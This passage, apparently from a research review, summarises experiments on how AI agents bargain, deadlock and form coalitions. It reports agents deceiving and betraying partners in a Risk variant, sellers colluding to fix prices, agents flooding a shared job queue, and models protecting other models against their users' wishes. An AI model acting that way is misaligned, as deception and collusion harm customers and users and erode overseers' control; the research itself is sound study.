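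The hopeful view is therefore most convincing for small, frequent deals. An agent that negotiates thousands of them a day can learn what its partners will accept, and each failure does little harm. Two systems from rival developers that meet once, in a dispute unlike any they have seen before, get no such practice. If both have already locked in their demands, they can't revise them after learning that they misjudged each other.

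## Experiments on negotiation between AI agents

Most experiments on bargaining between AI agents test small, repeatable deals, and agents based on language models usually complete them. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 simulated sales between pairs of agents, using five models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek V3. Each model bargained as both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products from Craigslist and Amazon.

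The seller posted a price, and the two agents then had up to ten rounds to make offers, exchange messages, accept or walk away. Each agent knew only its own limit, which was the most the buyer could pay or the least the seller could take. For 400 of the products, the buyer's limit was at least as high as the seller's, so a deal was possible. The models closed between 86 and 98 per cent of these sales on average, depending on the model and its role. The rational parties in Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-bid game closed 56 per cent of worthwhile trades. The comparison is loose, because the researchers drew the limits differently and the agents could look up past prices. Still, disputes over a single price seem unlikely to cause deadlock.

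Tough opening offers did not prevent deals. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, compared with about twice for the other models. It then conceded faster than any other seller, closed 96 per cent of its sales and took 77 per cent of the gains. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and had the lowest closing rate, at 86 per cent, and the smallest share of the gains, at 24 per cent. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), which reports on a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, found that dominant agents were especially good at claiming value, but warmer agents did better on all the main measures.

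For the other 200 products in the Yale experiment, no price suited both sides, but o3 as a buyer still got GPT-4.1 to sell below its minimum in 11.5 per cent of cases. A high rate of agreement can therefore include deals that leave one side worse off than no deal.

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small models to bargain, which showed that developers can change how readily an agent holds out. Training on examples of good negotiation roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but lowered their deal rate. A second stage of training, which rewarded the outcomes of live negotiations, raised the deal rate again but lost some of the gains.

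The five models in the tournament date from 2025 and are now several generations old. *PieArena* (2026) compared AI agents with students in 167 sessions at a leading business school, and found that several models negotiated at least as well as the students did. Agents have also closed real sales. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, in December 2025, agents running on Claude made 186 deals for the company's employees, worth just over $4,000 in total. A later market for second-hand books, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about what their own owners liked. That problem would remain even if the agents hid nothing from each other.

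### Telling agents what the other side wants

If hidden information is a major cause of bargaining failure, agents should do better when they know more about each other. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested this by having two agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, such as price, delivery date and warranty. They told the buyer, the seller, both or neither which terms mattered most to the other side, and ran 100 negotiations under each of these four conditions.

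The researchers set each agent's walk-away point at the worst contract it was allowed to sign. This made almost any contract within both agents' limits better for both than no deal, so the failed talks are clear cases of bargaining failure. Talks failed 13 per cent of the time when neither agent had the extra information, 14 per cent when both did, and 22 per cent when only the seller did.

The agents understood the information they were given, but it did not reliably help them. By the middle of the talks, more than 70 per cent of the priorities that informed buyers had attributed to the seller were correct. Yet informing only the seller lowered the seller's average score from 0.45 to 0.40 and raised the buyer's from 0.65 to 0.72, on a scale from 0 (walking away) to 1 (an ideal contract). Sellers tended to use the list of the buyer's priorities as a guide to what they should give the buyer,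 and asked for too little in return. The final price depended much more on the first price either agent named than on how much each cared about price.

Cosentino and colleagues then made the agents fill in a template before every offer, naming one thing they would give and one thing they wanted. This did not make the deals more efficient, and the share of failed talks between informed agents rose from 13 to 20 per cent. The rise may be due to chance, because talks with no extra information and no template failed 13 per cent of the time in one experiment and 5 per cent in the other.

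These agents ran on Qwen3-235B, and the researchers repeated the work with DeepSeek R1, another 2025 model. Newer models seem better at using information to bargain hard, but this can make the group worse off. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. These are much closer to the best models of December 2026, though not the strongest.

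One of their tests was a double auction with three buyers and three sellers, each trading a single item. Each agent submitted one sealed, final price. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices, as in Chatterjee and Samuelson's game, until the auction reached a pair whose bid was below the asking price. In one version, the agents knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In another, they knew everyone's exact values and costs.

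| Model | Share of possible gains with rankings only | Share with exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |

More information can prevent trades. Suppose an item costs the seller 20 dollars and is worth 80 to the buyer. If neither knows the other's figure, each may play safe, with the seller asking for 30 and the buyer offering 70, and they trade at 50. If both figures are public, the seller may ask for 65 because it knows the buyer can afford it, while the buyer offers 35 because it knows the seller would still profit. They don't trade, and together they lose the 60 dollars they could have gained.

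The results fit this explanation. With exact values, sellers using every model set their prices further above their costs, and buyers using nine of the ten models bid further below their values. The auctions still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, and for Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 those pairs could have produced over 99 per cent of the possible gains. Gains were lost because matched buyers and sellers named incompatible prices. Mixing models did not solve the problem, since all six combinations of four models did worse on average with exact values, by about 5 to 15 percentage points.

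In these failures, the agents knew that a good deal was available but made incompatible demands for their share of it, much like two systems that each lock in a demand for 60 of 100 units. No agent's values were hidden, so hidden information can't explain the failures, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not apply.

When agents could talk, exact information often helped them agree. In a separate test with one buyer, one seller and up to six messages, it raised Grok 4.7's rate of agreement from 80 to 100 per cent. But the deals heavily favoured the agent that spoke first, which also made the last offer that the other could only accept or reject. Grok 4.7 sellers took an average of 99 per cent of the gains when they spoke first and 17 per cent when they spoke second. Full disclosure therefore seems most likely to cause a breakdown when agents commit at the same time and cannot revise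 their demands.

Whether disclosure helped also depended on the model and the complexity of the deal. When two agents traded two kinds of resource, disclosing exact values lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 98 to 91 per cent of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72 to 86 per cent. With ten kinds of resource, good trades were harder to find, and disclosing exact values helped nine of the ten models. Erdogan and colleagues also tried giving the exact values to a mediator, which proposed trades that the agents could refuse, and this achieved nearly all the possible gains.

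### Five agents and a deadline

Negotiations among more than two agents can involve coalitions, and an agent may have to satisfy several others at once. Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced an influential test of such negotiations in 2023. Their agents negotiated several issues as a package, and each agent had private scores for the possible outcomes. One agent proposed a deal, the others supported it or suggested changes, and after a fixed number of rounds the first agent chose the final version. In some games, one agent was greedy or secretly tried to sabotage the talks, and that agent alone could sway the outcome. The models tested are long out of date, but later researchers have built on the design.

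*Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) reports the most extreme deadlock in these experiments. Andric asked whether language models could stand in for people in simulated negotiations. Good stand-ins should sometimes agree and sometimes fail to reach agreement, as people do.

Five agents negotiated over a new regulation in each of three scenarios. In the first, a financial regulator met two banks, an industry association and a public interest group to discuss limits on banks trading for their own profit. The second used the same case, but the industry acted as a united bloc. The third was about whose power should be cut first in an electricity emergency. The talks lasted up to fifteen turns, so each agent had at most three. On its turn, an agent saw its own ranked objectives, the demands it must not give up and the last five public moves. It then chose to support, oppose, concede, make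 a counter-proposal or leave, and gave a short reason. Every agent knew that the authority would decide any issues still open at the end.

A simple program classified the outcome from the agents' last ten moves, and the agents did not sign or vote on a text. The program recorded a compromise if at least 30 per cent of these moves were concessions and at least two agents had made them. It recorded a consensus if at least 80 per cent were support or concessions and the last full round contained only these two kinds of move. The authority decided the outcome in every other run.

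Andric ran each scenario 15 times with each model under each condition. In the basic condition, the agents had no private space to think or take notes. In another, Andric switched on the model's built-in reasoning, which lets it think privately before it answers. In the last, each agent instead kept a private ledger of short notes, which it rewrote before every move. The ledger had five headings: its own concessions, the others' concessions, the current state of the talks, its assessment of its opponents, and the issues still open.

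| Model | Agreements without notes | With built-in reasoning | With the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 43 of 45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 of 45 | not available | 32 of 45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 25 of 45 |

Without the ledger, the authority decided in 314 of 315 runs. Agents with built-in reasoning reached no agreement in any of 135 runs. With the ledger, the agents agreed in 141 of 180 runs.

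The talks failed in different ways. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 agents made a counter-proposal on all 675 of their turns. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) describes similar "polite loops" in a small study with Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which agents repeated a rejected approach in new words. DeepSeek agents with reasoning seemed much more flexible. In the electricity scenario, at least one agent softened its position in 14 of 15 runs, and no two runs followed the same sequence of moves. But every run still ended without a deal, with some party rejecting another's central demand, most often a demand by the electricity distributors to recover their costs. Checking only for varied moves and concessions would not have revealed this failure.

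The scenario with a united industry was a small test of whether blocs make agreement harder, and the bloc made no visible difference. Across the four models, agents with ledgers agreed in 43 of 60 runs when the industry was divided and 45 of 60 when it was united. Andric had written the alliance into the agents' instructions, so the result doesn't show whether agents would form such blocs themselves.

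### What made the ledger work

The ledger gave agents more room to write, more memory and a chance to reflect. Any of these might have led to the agreements, so Andric tested them separately.

| Change to the set-up | Runs | Agreements |
|---|---|---|
| More room to write, but no notes | 90 | 0 |
| Private notes on other subjects | 60 | 0 |
| Private thinking in any form the agent liked | 15 | 0 |
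| A ready-made summary of who had softened and how many turns remained | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini's built-in reasoning at three levels of effort | 90 | 0 |
| DeepSeek's built-in reasoning with more room to think | 45 | 2 |
| The ledger without the word "concession" | 10 | 10 |
| The ledger combined with DeepSeek's reasoning | 15 | 12 |

Andric concludes that agents reached agreement only when they wrote notes about the negotiation themselves. There is good evidence that notes on other subjects did not help. The ready-made summary is a weaker control, because the agents who received it made only counter-proposals. The summary therefore contained no concessions, whereas an agent with a ledger could record concessions once someone had made one. A fairer test would give agents a summary of talks in which some parties had already made concessions.

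Another possible explanation is that the software misread the agents' moves, since it counted any reply it could not interpret as opposition. Andric recounted the runs with built-in reasoning, treating every unreadable or missing reply as a concession. This added at most 3 agreements to any set of 15, except with Gemini at its highest level of reasoning, where so many replies were unreadable that Andric drew no conclusions about the agents' behaviour.

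### Was it rational to hold out?

The scenario may have caused the stalemate by giving the agents good reason not to agree. The authority settled open issues with no stated penalty, so a party could refuse every compromise and hope for a favourable ruling.

Andric's reply relies partly on simple scripted agents, which played the first scenario under the same rules. One kind became more likely to concede as the deadline approached, and groups of these agents agreed in 14 of 15 runs. In a typical version, an agent's chance of conceding would be about 15 per cent on turn 5 and about half on turn 10. Groups of agents that supported a deal once they had seen others soften enough agreed in 7 runs. Hardliners, which only made counter-proposals, never agreed. Agents that conceded only in response to another's concession also never agreed, because too few conceded first. GPT-5.2 behaved like the hardliners,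 and DeepSeek with reasoning behaved more like the agents that waited for others.

The scripted agents show that agreement was possible, but not that it was worthwhile, because they conceded based on the time or each other's moves, regardless of their objectives. Andric's scenarios don't score the possible outcomes, so nobody can identify a deal that all five parties should have preferred to a ruling. The 314 runs are stalemates, but they may not all be bargaining failures in the strict sense.

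The ledger's effect is better evidence against the idea that the agents held out for good reasons. The ledger did not change their objectives or the authority's role, yet it turned almost universal refusal into frequent agreement. If the agents had refused because they correctly judged that a ruling would serve them better, taking notes should not have changed their minds so often. But the ledger may have made them too willing to compromise. Of the 141 agreements, 136 were compromises and only five were consensus. This is also unlike human negotiations over regulations, which reach full consensus about a third of the time. Andric therefore does not recommend the ledger as a way to make simulations realistic.

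A short change to the instructions raised the rate of agreement from less than 1 per cent to 78 per cent, a far larger effect than any difference between the models, so quoting a single rate of deadlock for AI agents would be misleading. Andric collected the data between April and July 2026, and the models included a small version of Gemini and GPT-4.1, which was already old. Nobody seems to have published the same test with the leading models of December 2026.

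### Voting on a complete deal

The closest test with newer models suggests that five agents can often agree without a ledger. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) adapted the game by Abdelnabi and colleagues. Five agents took turns proposing a complete deal on five issues, and the others voted on it at once. Four of the five had to accept a deal within fifteen rounds. Each agent had private scores for every option and a minimum total score below which it would do better with no deal.

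One of the five agents had a secret goal of making the talks fail. Since it could vote against every proposal, a deal normally needed the votes of all four others, so any one of them could block it. Every game had at least one deal that met the minimum requirements of all four, so when the talks failed, the agents had missed a deal they could have accepted. With reasoning on, Grok 4.1 Fast agents agreed in 41.5 per cent of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents in 47 per cent. The newer DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini agreed in about 95 per cent.

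The last two belong to model families that almost never agreed in Andric's tests without a ledger. They may negotiate better than DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, but the rules also differed. An agent with a complete offer and a score for it can tell whether to accept. Andric's agents had no numbers to compare and had to settle several issues through general moves such as "support" and "counter". Running the newer models in Andric's scenarios would show how much of the difference comes from the models rather than the rules.

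Some honest agents, as well as the saboteur, made agreement harder. The researchers had told two of the four honest agents to bargain hard, and these two rejected most of the offers that met their own minimum (72 per cent with Gemini and 81 per cent with Grok). Some votes also failed because agents expected them to fail. In one final round, an agent rejected a deal because it assumed that two others would reject it anyway. One of those two accepted, and the game ended without a deal.

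Sarker and colleagues then had the agents rate each other's trustworthiness after every game. By the fifth game, most agents correctly rated the saboteur lowest. However, the ratings alone did not significantly raise agreement, just as more information was not enough in the car sale. Telling the agents how to use the ratings raised Grok's agreement rate by 9 to 23 percentage points compared with having no ratings, but usually did little for Gemini.

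Agents could also agree often but make bad deals. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 Mini agents agreed in 99.5 per cent of games, but in about two-thirds of those agreements at least one agent had accepted less than its minimum. Reasoning cut that share to 15 per cent and barely reduced the number of deals. In Andric's game, reasoning made no difference to whether the agents agreed.

### Coalition talks that cannot fail

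Some simulations remove the possibility of deadlock. In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) recreated the talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. They trained a separate version of Google's Gemma 3 27B on each party's manifesto because they expected an ordinary model to be too neutral and agreeable to defend a party's position for long. By contrast, Andric's agents refused every compromise without such training.

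Agents for the three parties that had governed together negotiated 22 policy areas. Another agent, built from the largest party's model, acted as the formateur, who leads coalition talks and drafts the agreement. It was supposed to be a neutral broker, and it produced a final text after four rounds regardless of what the parties had said. Across three simulations, about 46 per cent of the proposals in these texts matched the real coalition agreement at least partly, but only 10 per cent matched it fully. Many of the rest contained invented details, such as budgets and deadlines.

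The researchers chose the coalition's members in advance and let the formateur judge whether the parties had reached a balanced consensus. The simulation can therefore suggest what a compromise might contain, but not whether these parties would have formed a coalition or accepted the text. It would test deadlock much better if each party could reject the draft or leave to negotiate with others. Another limitation is that the simulation used Gemma 3, a small model from 2025.

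## Experiments on which agents side together

Van Mulders and colleagues fixed their coalitions in advance, as did Andric, so their experiments could not test whether AI systems would form rival coalitions, which is the second premise of the worry about deadlock. Other researchers have let agents choose their partners. Depending on the rules, these agents have formed brief alliances, united in a single group or split into factions.

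### Alliances when only one player can win

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a four-player variant of the board game Risk. Each player secretly aims to control two particular regions of the map, and the first to do so wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border. On each turn, a player can open one private conversation of up to eight messages, and can also send troops to strengthen a rival. Players can promise each other anything, but promises aren't binding. The agents ran on six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the players held more than 16,000 conversations across 1,100 games.

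About 94 per cent of the agents' conversations ended in a deal, such as a promise not to attack, to share information or to send troops. The agents kept about 70 per cent of their commitments, and their private reasoning showed deception in about a fifth of the conversations. In one game, the yellow player allied with both blue and green, then persuaded blue to attack green. When blue later betrayed yellow, yellow pretended to forgive it, kept receiving blue's troops, and then betrayed blue to win the game.

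Forty people also played 82 games, each against three agents. The table compares them with agents that played from the same starting positions.

| | People | Random mix of the six models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that ended in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises to send troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
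| Commitments kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |

One passage of the paper gives the people's deal rate as 83.5 per cent, but that is still well below the agents' rate. People also gave away far less in their deals. The differences between people and the mixed agents in accepting first offers and keeping commitments could be due to chance, but the differences between people and Gemini 3.1 Pro are clear.

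The agents probably lost games because they agreed too readily. When O'Neill and colleagues told an agent to ask for more, it still closed 95 per cent of its deals, and its win rate rose from 22 to 31 per cent. Encouraging it to deceive raised its win rate to 33 per cent. An agent that could not negotiate won only 12 per cent of its games. Telling an agent to stick with one partner made it keep more of its commitments, but its win rate fell to 17 per cent, though this fall could be due to chance.

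The mixed agents seldom attacked players they had approached for talks, which made them more loyal than people in this respect. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, switched between talking and attacking about as freely as people did. Stronger players may therefore shift alliances more easily, though the evidence comes from only one model.

Only one player could win, so every alliance had to end and the four players had no reason to form a lasting group. The game is good evidence that agents can form and drop alliances without getting stuck in negotiations, but it can't show whether they would prefer a single bloc if one were worth having.

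### Groups that nobody wants to leave

Economists study more lasting groups with hedonic games, in which each player cares only about who is in its own group. A partition, or division of all the players into groups, is Nash-stable if no player would rather move to another group or be alone. Nash stability tests only moves by one player at a time, whereas the core also tests whether several players would rather leave together.

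Some hedonic games have no Nash-stable partition. For example, if A wants to work with B but B wants to work alone, B leaves whenever they are together and A joins B whenever they are apart, so the cycle can continue forever.

Guo and colleagues had six agents sort themselves into groups to answer questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. Two agents ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3. In each round, the agents said whether they would rather be in another group, and one of them could move. The researchers counted an attempt as stable if, within 30 rounds, the agents reached a point where none said it would rather move. They ran 400 attempts with each set of instructions.

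| What the agents had to do | Gave the same answer when asked again | Reached a Nash-stable partition |
|---|---|---|
| State a preference | 64% | 41.8% |
| Reason step by step first | 74% | 58.4% |
| Compare the groups' skills, likely results and coordination costs first | 86% | 73.2% |

Random groups were stable 28 per cent of the time.

Inconsistent preferences destabilise the groups because each attempt involves several close decisions, about five by Guo and colleagues' estimate. An agent that repeats its answer 86 per cent of the time has a 47 per cent chance of being consistent on all five. At 64 per cent, the chance falls to 11 per cent. The groups were stable more often than these figures suggest, presumably because an agent that changes its mind does not always move. In one failed attempt, an agent repeatedly joined and left the same group. To an observer, this would look like the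 majority cycle in divide-the-dollar, but the agent had not received a better offer.

A stable partition was not necessarily a good one. Under the researchers' formula for valuing groups, every agent would have scored more than 0.5 alone, while no group could have given each member more than 0.32, so the agents should all have worked alone. The experiment is better evidence about whether agents stick to their preferences than about whether they choose useful partners. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well be more consistent.

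Mixing models made little difference to stability. With the most detailed instructions, the mixed groups were stable 73 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 74 per cent for groups that used only one of the three models. The mixed groups also answered more questions correctly.

### Sellers that act as one group

Pricing experiments provide the best evidence that agents would form a single group. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a market with three to eight sellers, each with the same costs and the goal of maximising its own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without a direct channel, they still colluded by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public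 board.

Each seller in such a market is tempted to undercut the rest. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a version in which four sellers earn 0.08 each per round if they compete at a price of 1.33, and 0.20 each if they all charge the monopoly price of about 2.05. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others keep charging the monopoly price earns 0.34 and leaves them with 0.08. But over many rounds, a price war costs the seller more than it gains from one cut.

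The sellers also had an easier problem than A, B and C had with their shared machine. Sellers with equal costs earn the same profit when they charge the same price, so they can collude without first arguing over shares.

Colluding sellers do not always keep prices high. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two patient sellers kept prices 22 per cent above the competitive level and three kept them 36 per cent above it, but the markup fell to 11 per cent with four sellers and 3 per cent with five. With two sellers, the markup fell to 10 per cent when one cared only about immediate profit and to 7 per cent when one saw less of its rival's past prices. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference. Anthropic's groups of up to eight may have sustained collusion better because of newer models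 or the public price board, but the two experiments differ too much to tell.

Lee tested whether sellers from different developers would also collude, using one cheap model with little or no reasoning from each of four developers. The sellers could not communicate. When all four sellers used Claude, they gained 79 per cent of the extra profit available from full collusion, compared with 72 per cent for Gemini and 24 per cent for DeepSeek. GPT sellers gained nothing, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled.

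On average, mixed markets were about as collusive as markets with one model. Only markets with all four models were significantly less collusive. Which models were in a market mattered more than how many different ones there were. Gemini opened with the highest prices, and adding it usually made a market more collusive. Two GPT sellers were enough to stop any market from settling.

Among the mixed sellers, DeepSeek earned the most profit, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini raised the general price level, but its partners charged a few cents less and took more of the sales. Once a market had settled, Gemini cut its price in response to only about one in five new undercuts. Agents can therefore keep cooperating even when the deal favours some of them, at least if those who gain less don't retaliate much.

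Similar agents may also form smaller groups when they compete for something scarce. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* that sellers colluded without a communication channel, in a setting where a high price can benefit all of them. They also tested agents in a queue for cheap computing time, where a place at the front benefits only some, and found that pairs sometimes moved each other forward and delayed everyone else.

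The simulated customers only choose what to buy, so these markets do not test Davidson's suggestion that people could split a coalition of AIs by offering one member a better deal.

### Copies that make the same choice

A single group might also form because copies of one model think alike. Anthropic found many cases of agents thinking alike. When 30 agents began building a computer game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, researchers asked a group to create something impressive, and more than half of the agents built either a compiler that could compile itself or a ray tracer, a program that simulates light to draw realistic pictures.

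Agents can make the same choice without cooperating. Agents that shared a limited job queue, with no other way to coordinate, all tried to get ahead by sending constant requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's score.

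This result weakens Ruthenis's argument that similar reasoning would lead capable systems to conspire. Anthropic's agents chose alike, but they chose the option that hurt them all, so similarity alone was not enough to produce cooperation. More capable systems might still cooperate because they notice that their choices are linked.

The choice that copies settle on can also depend on how many there are. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. In their game, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, and both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. They measured how often four older models would choose each word after every possible history, then used the results to simulate groups of many sizes.

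GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" had no initial preference, but groups of three that reached agreement chose "African" 60 per cent of the time. The share rose to 72 per cent for groups of ten, 98 per cent for groups of a hundred and practically 100 per cent for groups of a thousand. Interaction can create a bias because each agent's next choice depends on its recent meetings, so a small bias in how agents respond to those meetings can spread through the group. Interaction can even reverse a preference. A single Llama agent favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

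A test with a few copies may give the wrong idea of what thousands would do. Most of the simulated groups reached agreement, but large Llama groups failed to settle on one word for two of the eleven pairs.

The results also suggest how separate blocs could arise without any conflict of interest. Groups based on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while those based on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", even though single agents of all four models had almost the same initial preference. If two such groups later had to work together, their habits would be incompatible. Flint and colleagues did not mix models, so their results don't show how easily the groups would adapt to each other.

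### Shared training, labels and interests

Shared interest explains who sides with whom better than shared training does. In Lee's mixed markets, different models with the same interest in high prices colluded, on average, about as much as copies of one model did. But when Anthropic gave copies of one model incompatible instructions, they sabotaged each other. Instructions and interests are hard to separate in these experiments, because an agent's goals usually come from its instructions. Systems with persistent goals of their own might form different alliances.

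Other evidence for loyalty among copies is mixed. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared how 16 models treated copies of themselves and other models. Most cooperated with other models about as much as with copies, or somewhat less. The lower rates may not reflect favouritism, since a model that reciprocates will cooperate less with a less cooperative partner. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), telling models that they were playing against themselves generally made them contribute less to a common fund if their instructions favoured the group, and more if their instructions were selfish. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) found that every model it evaluated sometimes protected another model against its users' wishes.

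Agents can also split along labels unrelated to their training. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested groups of 9 to 25 agents from three to five model families. The agents had to elect a leader or vote members out until only a few remained. They all had the same goal, and none gained by supporting its own family. Yet factions appeared in all 24 set-ups where agents saw family labels, and in none of the 12 without labels.

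The researchers then gave the agents false labels. In one elimination game with twelve agents, the factions matched the false labels at 0.58 and the true families at 0.03, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Factions also formed when the labels were only colours. Across the cooperative tasks, showing labels lowered the success rate from 96 to 81 per cent and increased the number of rounds by about 30 per cent. The agents shared a goal, so they did worse because they coordinated badly. Hiding the labels prevented this, but agents that bargain for different owners will usually need to know whom they are dealing with.

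Labels seem to matter less when agents must give something up to favour their own group. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names and let them share points for ten rounds. Each agent then divided ten more points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Among the twelve OpenAI models that strongly favoured their own group when they could keep nothing, a label alone was typically worth about six points. This fell to about two when agents could keep some of the points. Del Giudice and colleagues' agents gave up nothing by supporting a peer with the same label, which may explain why labels had such a large effect on them.

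The group behaviour agents had seen mattered more. In 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, ten rounds of history increased favouritism by roughly 3.5 to 8 points, and the effect extended to strangers with the same label. Chen also replaced the real history with invented ones. GPT-5.6 Terra favoured its own group by nine points when the invented history showed each group favouring itself, and by almost nothing when it showed everyone sharing equally. When the history showed its own group favouring the other group, the model also favoured the other group by nine points.

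Early behaviour could have a lasting effect on whether some systems form blocs. When GPT-6 Astra played from the start, it split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, so its groups never became rivals. When it was shown an invented history in which each group had favoured itself, it favoured its own group by 5.6 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly, but Claude Opus 5.5 barely favoured its own group even after seeing the invented history.

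On most models, agents rarely left a group once it had formed. Chen gave agents 2,304 chances to move to another group, including a richer one, without losing any of their wealth. On eight of the 15 OpenAI models no agent moved, and on six others at most 10 per cent did. When a richer group invited them to join, 93 per cent of GPT-4o agents accepted, but at most 3 per cent did on six other OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, and on the three Claude models.

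Agents were much more likely to leave when their own group mistreated them. After two members targeted an agent for five rounds while the rest went along, at least 92 per cent of the victims on 14 of the 15 models gave up three of their ten points to leave. A large enough bribe might also persuade agents to leave. The free moves offered no immediate payment, and bidding wars broke up some coalitions in Kumar and colleagues' experiment.

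## Experiments with shared resources and incompatible instructions

Researchers have run shared-resource experiments on agents with a common goal, agents whose users compete for one budget, and agents whose instructions contradict each other. Comparing these cases helps distinguish bargaining failures from other kinds of stall.

### A circle in which everyone waits

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on the dining philosophers problem, which computer scientists have used since the 1960s to study deadlock. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. An agent needs both adjacent forks to eat, and puts them down afterwards. The researchers instructed every agent to avoid deadlock, maximise the group's meals and share them fairly, so they had no conflicting goals to bargain over.

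Suppose that all five agents reach for the fork on their left at the same moment. Each gets one, because each wants a different fork. Every agent now needs the fork on its right, but the neighbour on that side is holding it while waiting for the next agent's fork, and so on around the table. This circular wait would end if one agent put its fork down, but if all five do so together and then reach left again, they recreate it.

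The table shows how often groups of five got stuck when they moved at the same time and could not talk.

| Agents | Runs that deadlocked |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% |
| Agents that chose at random | 13% |

Random agents did well because they seldom all made the same choice. With only 20 or 30 runs for each model, the ranking is uncertain, and GPT-5.2's rate could be the same as the random agents'. The test counted a run as deadlocked as soon as every agent held exactly one fork, although any agent could have released its fork on the next turn. The figures are therefore a better measure of how often agents reached this state than of whether they could have got out of it.

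Taking turns should prevent deadlock, because each agent can see what the others have just done. GPT-5.2, Gemini and Llama agents never deadlocked when they took turns. Claude Opus 4.5 agents still deadlocked in 60 per cent of runs, because they chose to wait on more than a third of their turns in those runs and ran out of time.

The first version of *DPBench*, from February 2026, reported deadlock rates above 95 per cent in some conditions and found that communication did not help. It attributed the deadlocks to agents independently reasoning their way to the same strategy. The revised version found that communication could help if agents had enough rounds of messages. One round barely changed Gemini's deadlock rate of 87 per cent, but three rounds before each move cut it to zero in 20 runs. In a single round, all the agents announce their plans at once, so they need further rounds to notice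 that their plans clash and choose different ones.

Telling even-numbered agents to reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered agents to reach for the left fork first worked just as well, without any messages. Some neighbours then reach for the same fork first, and the one that fails to get it holds nothing. Its other fork stays free for the neighbour on that side, so somebody can eat. Telling agents to wait for a turn or two at random also prevented deadlock, but the group ate less than half as many meals. Letting agents remember earlier turns made no clear difference.

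Groups of ten Gemini agents deadlocked in only 10 per cent of runs. If agents always made identical choices, groups of ten would deadlock as often as groups of five, so similar reasoning cannot fully explain the deadlocks.

The agents at the table share a goal, so they have little reason to object to a rule that lets them all eat. But A, B and C would object to a rule for their shared machine if it determined which of them got the largest share.

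### Broken promises with nothing to gain

Agents can also fail to cooperate when their goals don't conflict. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks in which each agent had to add one feature to the same program. The two features were compatible, but adding them usually meant changing the same parts of the code. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other. Software then merged their work and tested both features.

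Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent doing both jobs. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 69 per cent with two agents to 30 per cent with four. Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines but did not raise their success rate. One pair agreed on who would edit which lines, then failed because they had not discussed what values the code should use.

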